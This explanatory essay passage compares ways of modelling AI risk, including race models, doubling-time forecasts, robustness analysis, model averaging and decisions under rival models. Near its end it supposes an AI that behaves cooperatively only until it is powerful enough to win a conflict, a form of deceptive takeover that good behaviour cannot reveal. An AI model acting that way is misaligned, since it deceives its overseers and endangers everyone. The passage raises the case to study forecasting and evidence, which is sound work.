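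Suppose profits grow 5% a year if both companies race, and getting ahead of safety brings a constant annual risk of disaster. If they start level with safety, both do better by keeping pace with it than by racing when that risk is above (1 − g) × 5%, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed. The risk has to be above 2.5% a year if safety advances at half their top speed, but only above 1% if it advances at 80%, because they then give up much less growth by keeping pace. But neither company can be sure that the other will hold back, and Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the companies can.

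The companies in Gan's model can't respond to each other in this way, because each chooses one level of spending and keeps it. To decide which model is closer to reality, we would need to know how quickly companies notice a rival speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their latest systems for a while.

A racer might also ignore the danger altogether. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe doesn't affect either side's decision about when to deploy, because both would suffer it no matter who caused it. If so, making the catastrophe less severe wouldn't tempt anyone to deploy sooner.

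#### How people behave in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people respond to risk in a simple race. The 338 players competed in pairs. In each round, a safe move took a player forward one step, while an unsafe move moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe moves also raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

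Players were no more likely to choose unsafe moves when the maximum was 60% than when it was 90%. If AI developers behaved like this, they wouldn't speed up enough to lose much of the benefit of safety research, and the original argument would hold up fairly well. Players chose unsafe moves more often when the maximum was 10%, but after the first round this difference was not statistically significant once Fernández Domingos and Han accounted for how the race was going. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

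In analyses the researchers hadn't planned, players were more likely to make an unsafe move if their opponent had just made one, and tended to do so more when they were behind. If companies behave like these players, how fast they develop AI may depend more on what their rivals are doing than on how dangerous they think AI is.

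## How can rival models be tested against each other?

Replacing an assumption often leaves a researcher with two defensible models that give opposite answers. We saw this with the AI race, where the answer depended on whether companies can respond to each other's speed.

Rival models can be tested against each other with structural sensitivity analysis, which changes a model's structure one assumption at a time. Modellers usually just try a range of values for each parameter and report how far the answer moves. This doesn't help to choose between rival models, because every run has the same structure. Sytsma's 1,000 simulations, for example, drew parameters from wide ranges, but agents in Agent World were perfect substitutes for people in all of them.

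### Does each doubling take as long as the last?

Much of a 2025 dispute about the AI 2027 scenario concerned the structure of the model behind it. The blogger titotal attacked the scenario's calculations in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response, says much of the criticism concerned a "superexponential" growth curve, on which each doubling of AI's time horizon takes less time than the one before. The response was written by someone who had already set the chance of such growth to about zero when experimenting with the forecast's code.

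To see how much this matters, suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months, METR's recent figure. After that, either every doubling takes 3.6 months or each takes 10% less time than the last:

| Increase in time horizon | Every doubling takes 3.6 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 36 months | 23 months |
| 1,000,000-fold | 72 months | 32 months |
| Without limit | Never | 36 months |

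Physical limits would intervene before the last row came true. But a constant doubling time, however short, can't produce a limitless increase by any date. Changing it from 2 to 6 months only changes the first answer from 20 to 60 months.

A model's structure also affects which parameters look important. Suppose two people disagree about whether AI needs a thousandfold or a millionfold improvement to transform the economy. With a constant doubling time, their forecasts are three years apart. If doublings speed up, the forecasts are only about eight months apart, so the disagreement matters little.

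For a fair comparison, both versions must fit the same record, so both start with a doubling time of 3.6 months. Testing one assumption at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of assumptions. In the example of an AI deciding whether to attack, growth favoured peace only if that growth depended on people. Five yes-or-no assumptions give 32 possible models, and changing them one at a time covers only six, including the original.

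### What AI risk modellers do now

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to model catastrophic risks from AI, mainly its misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Modellers have not agreed on a common structure for their models. Some use fault trees, which work backwards from a disaster to the failures that could cause it. Others use event trees, which work forwards from an initial failure, or Bayesian networks, which link causes and effects through conditional probabilities. If two groups model the same threat in different ways, it is hard even to compare their results.

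Most of the models are static. They show a likely attack against defences that stay the same, although real attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. A standard Bayesian network can't contain loops, so choosing one rules out this feedback unless the modeller extends the network. The modeller could add time steps, or simulate each attacker and defender separately, but both approaches require more parameters.

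Most models also treat their parameters as independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, since an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software escape detection. But dropping the assumption can add many correlations to estimate. Five parameters form 10 pairs that might be correlated, and ten form 45. With so little data, the extra detail may only make a guess look precise.

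Participants increasingly agreed that the field needs several models rather than one. Jackson and colleagues argue that we can be more confident in a result if models with different structures give similar answers. When the answers diverge, the difference shows which assumptions matter most.

Two models can also differ on the size of a risk but rank the ways to reduce it in the same order. Suppose the annual damage from AI-assisted hacking is $2 billion in one model and $40 billion in another. In both, fixing software would halve the damage, while training staff would cut it by a fifth. If the two programmes cost the same, a government that can afford only one should fix software, whichever model is right. But if each costs $3 billion a year, whether to do anything depends on which model is right, because fixing software would save $1 billion a year in the first and $20 billion in the second.

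### Is agreement between models evidence?

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the biologist Levins (1966) gave the classic argument for using several models. All models contain false simplifications, so it can be hard to tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins recommended studying the same problem with models that simplify in different ways but share one biological assumption. If the models give similar results, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Philosophers call this method robustness analysis.

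Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, illustrates it with a pesticide that kills both predators and their prey. The simplest model has V prey and P predators:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a is the rate at which predators catch prey, and b is the number of new predators each catch supports. The average number of predators is P = r/a and the average number of prey is V = m/(ab), so the average number of prey depends on the predators' death rate but not on the prey's growth rate.

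We can put in some numbers. Let r be 1, m be 0.5, a be 0.01 and b be 0.1, and suppose the pesticide lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7. The second model adds a limit of 2,000 on the prey the habitat can support. The third also limits each predator to 20 prey a year:

| Model | Prey, before and after | Predators, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 500 → 700 | 100 → 80 |
| Limited habitat | 500 → 700 | 75 → 52 |
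| Limited habitat and appetite | 575 → 862 | 82 → 56 |

The prey become more common in all three models, even though the pesticide kills them. The simplest model also predicts that both populations will rise and fall for ever, but this prediction fails once the habitat has a limit.

Levins also gave an example of a fragile result. A standard equation for population growth can imply that species which breed faster have smaller populations on average, but adding a term for losses to predators can reverse this. If a habitat can hold 1,000 animals and predators remove them at a rate of 10% a year, a species that grows at 20% a year settles at 500 animals, and one that grows at 40% settles at 750.

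#### The objection and two replies

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement between models guarantees a true result only if we know that at least one of the models is true. Usually we know that all of them are false, or don't know whether any is true. The models may then agree because they share a feature that may not exist in the world.

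In the world models of 1972, for example, the runs with better technology all ended in collapse, partly because technology could not keep improving in any of them.

Weisberg accepts that agreement between models doesn't confirm a result by itself. In his account, robustness analysis yields a conditional claim: if predators and prey control each other's numbers in a certain way, a pesticide will help the prey, other things being equal. Past success in describing populations with such equations supports that claim. To apply it to a particular lake or field, a researcher still has to show that the animals there control each other's numbers in that way and that nothing else interferes.

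Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, claim more for robustness analysis. They separate assumptions about the causes a modeller cares about from those that only make the mathematics manageable. A model can be right about the causes even if its mathematical simplifications are false.

One of their examples is Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry clusters in one region. To avoid modelling a transport industry, Krugman assumed that part of every shipment melts on the way, like an iceberg. Later economists changed both this assumption and the description of what consumers want, and reached the same main conclusions. That makes it less likely that the result came from the melting assumption. If we already trusted the model's assumptions about causes more than its mathematical shortcuts, we should now also have more confidence in the result.

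This seems right, but it only protects against mistakes in the assumptions that somebody varied.

#### When the models share a mistake

Suppose we think a conclusion is 50% likely to be true, and five models each give the right answer 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and all five support the conclusion, its probability rises to 99.9%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the models share a flaw that would make all five support the conclusion whether or not it is true. Their agreement then raises the probability only to about 80%, as much as one model without the flaw would. Adding a hundred more models with the same potential flaw would not help.

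Even this calculation may overstate how much agreement between models supports their conclusion, because it treats models like measuring instruments. *The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris, 2021) gives the example of someone who steps on several bathroom scales from different manufacturers and sees 300 pounds on all of them. The obvious explanation is that the person weighs 300 pounds, because weight causes the readings. But the truth of a model's conclusion doesn't cause the model to reach it, so it doesn't explain why several models agree unless we have some other reason to think they represent the world well.

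If ten models of AI risk agree and all of them hold people's behaviour constant, an eleventh that lets people respond is more useful than ten more that don't, even if it is cruder.

### Averaging models instead of choosing one

Bayesian model averaging weights each model by the probability that it is the best one, given how well it has predicted events so far. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the models' forecasts. Jackson and colleagues note that climate scientists and epidemiologists use this method, and that it has produced well-calibrated probabilities in weather forecasting.

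Suppose model A gives a 30% chance of rain every day and model B gives 60%. We start with equal weights, and it rains on six of the next ten days. That record is about 6.8 times as likely under B, so B's weight rises to 87%. The combined forecast for the next day is 0.13 × 30% + 0.87 × 60%, or about 56%.

Catastrophes give us much less to learn from. Suppose model A gives a 0.1% annual chance of an AI catastrophe, model B gives 3%, and we start by giving the two models equal weight. After ten years without a catastrophe, B's weight falls only from 50% to 43%. If, under B, the danger starts only when AI reaches a level it didn't reach in those ten years, they are no evidence against B. People also build these models to help prevent a catastrophe, which is the event that would test them.

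The weights in an average of rival models depend mostly on judgement, and even equal weights, which seem neutral, can be misleading. If someone builds three versions of model A and one of model B, then weights all four equally, B gets 25% of the weight instead of 50%. Anyone who averages models therefore has to decide which ones are really different.

### Deciding without agreeing

A decision may not need precise weights. Suppose deploying an AI system now could cause a loss of 100. The chance of this is 2% under model A and 40% under model B. A delay would cause a loss of 5 but remove the danger.

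Under A, deploying now has an expected loss of 2, which is less than 5, so it is better to proceed. Under B the expected loss is 40, so it is better to delay. If B has weight w, the expected loss is:

2 × (1 − w) + 40 × w = 2 + 38w

This is more than 5 when w is above 3/38, or about 8%. Someone who gives B a 10% weight and someone who gives it 90% should therefore both choose to delay, even if they still disagree about which model is right.

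The answer depends on its own structural assumption, that delay removes all of the danger. If delay removes only half, it is justified only when B's weight is at least 21%. If it removes a tenth, it isn't justified even for someone who is certain of B. Delay could also increase the danger if it lets a more careless developer go first. People who agree on the weights may therefore still reach opposite decisions if they disagree about what delay would achieve.

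Averaging also works badly when one model predicts an enormous loss. Suppose a third model gives a 40% chance of losing 1,000,000. Adding it to A with a weight of 0.001% is enough to justify delay. The decision then depends on whether a speculative model deserves a weight of 0.001% or a tenth of that, which nobody can estimate.

It is often worth finding out which model is right before deciding. Suppose a study could settle this for certain, and we give A and B equal weight. Without the study, we delay and lose 5. With it, we have an even chance of learning that A is right and proceeding, with an expected loss of 2, or learning that B is right and delaying, with a loss of 5. The expected loss with the study is therefore 3.5, so the study is worth up to 1.5. It would be worth up to 2.7 to someone who gives B a 10% weight, but only 0.3 to someone who gives it 90%, because they would very probably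 still delay after seeing the result.

### Finding observations that tell frames apart

To test frames against each other, we need predictions that they don't share. Orzack and Sober made this point against robustness analysis, but both sides accept it. Levins's reply, *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), also describes modellers looking for conclusions that distinguish one explanation from another.

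A prediction used to test a model should follow from the model's structure rather than from one choice of parameters. For example, one dispute is about whether doublings of AI's time horizon are speeding up. With a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it grows 14-fold. Measuring 14-fold growth wouldn't settle the dispute, because a constant doubling time of 3.1 months gives the same result.

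The second year is a much better test. If the doubling time is constant, the horizon grows by the same factor in both years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon grows 14-fold in the first year and about 96-fold in the second. So the two sides could agree now to compare growth in the two years. They should also agree on how to measure the horizon, and on how much faster it must grow in the second year to count against a constant doubling time.

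Other disputes allow similar tests, with deadlines that the two sides would have to negotiate:

| Dispute | One frame predicts | The rival predicts | Possible deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can thinking replace experiments? | With compute fixed, 100 times as many AI researchers only double the pace of progress | The pace rises tenfold | 6 months |
| Do firms adapt to AI hacking? | Losses keep rising as attackers' AI improves | Losses rise, then fall as firms protect themselves | 3 years |
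| Does safety research make a race faster? | Developers keep the same speed after a safety advance | They speed up | 1 year |

An AI company could run the first test itself by giving teams of different sizes the same computing power. This would be more informative than estimating the elasticity from past spending, because those estimates depended on how researchers counted experiments. The figures assume that the company already uses ten times its original research labour, with ρ at −0.4 in the first frame and 0 in the rival frame.

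A good test also needs an outcome that is much more likely under one frame than the other. If the outcome has an 80% chance under the first frame and a 20% chance under the second, seeing it should move an undecided person from 50% to 80% confidence in the first. If the chances are 55% and 45%, they should move only to 55%. This is one reason the Forecasting Research Institute's near-term questions did so little to bring the views of sceptics and concerned participants closer together.

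Each side should also write down what would excuse a failed prediction. If horizons stop growing because a war cuts off the supply of chips, believers in faster doublings can reasonably ask for another test, but they should have named that exception beforehand. Otherwise, each side can explain away any result.

Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model when nobody can test the whole. For example, experimenters can give novice hackers an AI system, measure how much better they do at a set task, and compare the result with the model's figure. Jackson and colleagues also recommend recording each assumption, the evidence for it and how confident the modellers are in it. The modellers would then check the affected assumptions whenever a new attack method or a much more capable AI system appeared, without waiting for a scheduled review.

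### What observation can't settle

Some frames make the same predictions until it is too late. Suppose one person thinks an AI is reliably cooperative, while another thinks it will cooperate only until it is powerful enough to win a conflict. Both expect it to behave well until then, so years of good behaviour don't favour either view. Examining the AI's internal activity might reveal a difference, if researchers could interpret it well enough. Otherwise, people have to decide without knowing which view is right, as in the example of delay.

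Other disagreements come from values. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching superintelligence is worth up to a 97% risk of extinction if only people now alive count, but only up to about a 1.3% risk if later generations count too and AI would not otherwise change their lives. Two people who agree that the risk is 10%, and agree on every other fact about AI, could therefore make opposite decisions about launching because they disagree about whose lives count. Better evidence might lower their estimate of the risk below 1.3%, in which case both would launch, but it couldn't settle whether to count people who haven't been born.
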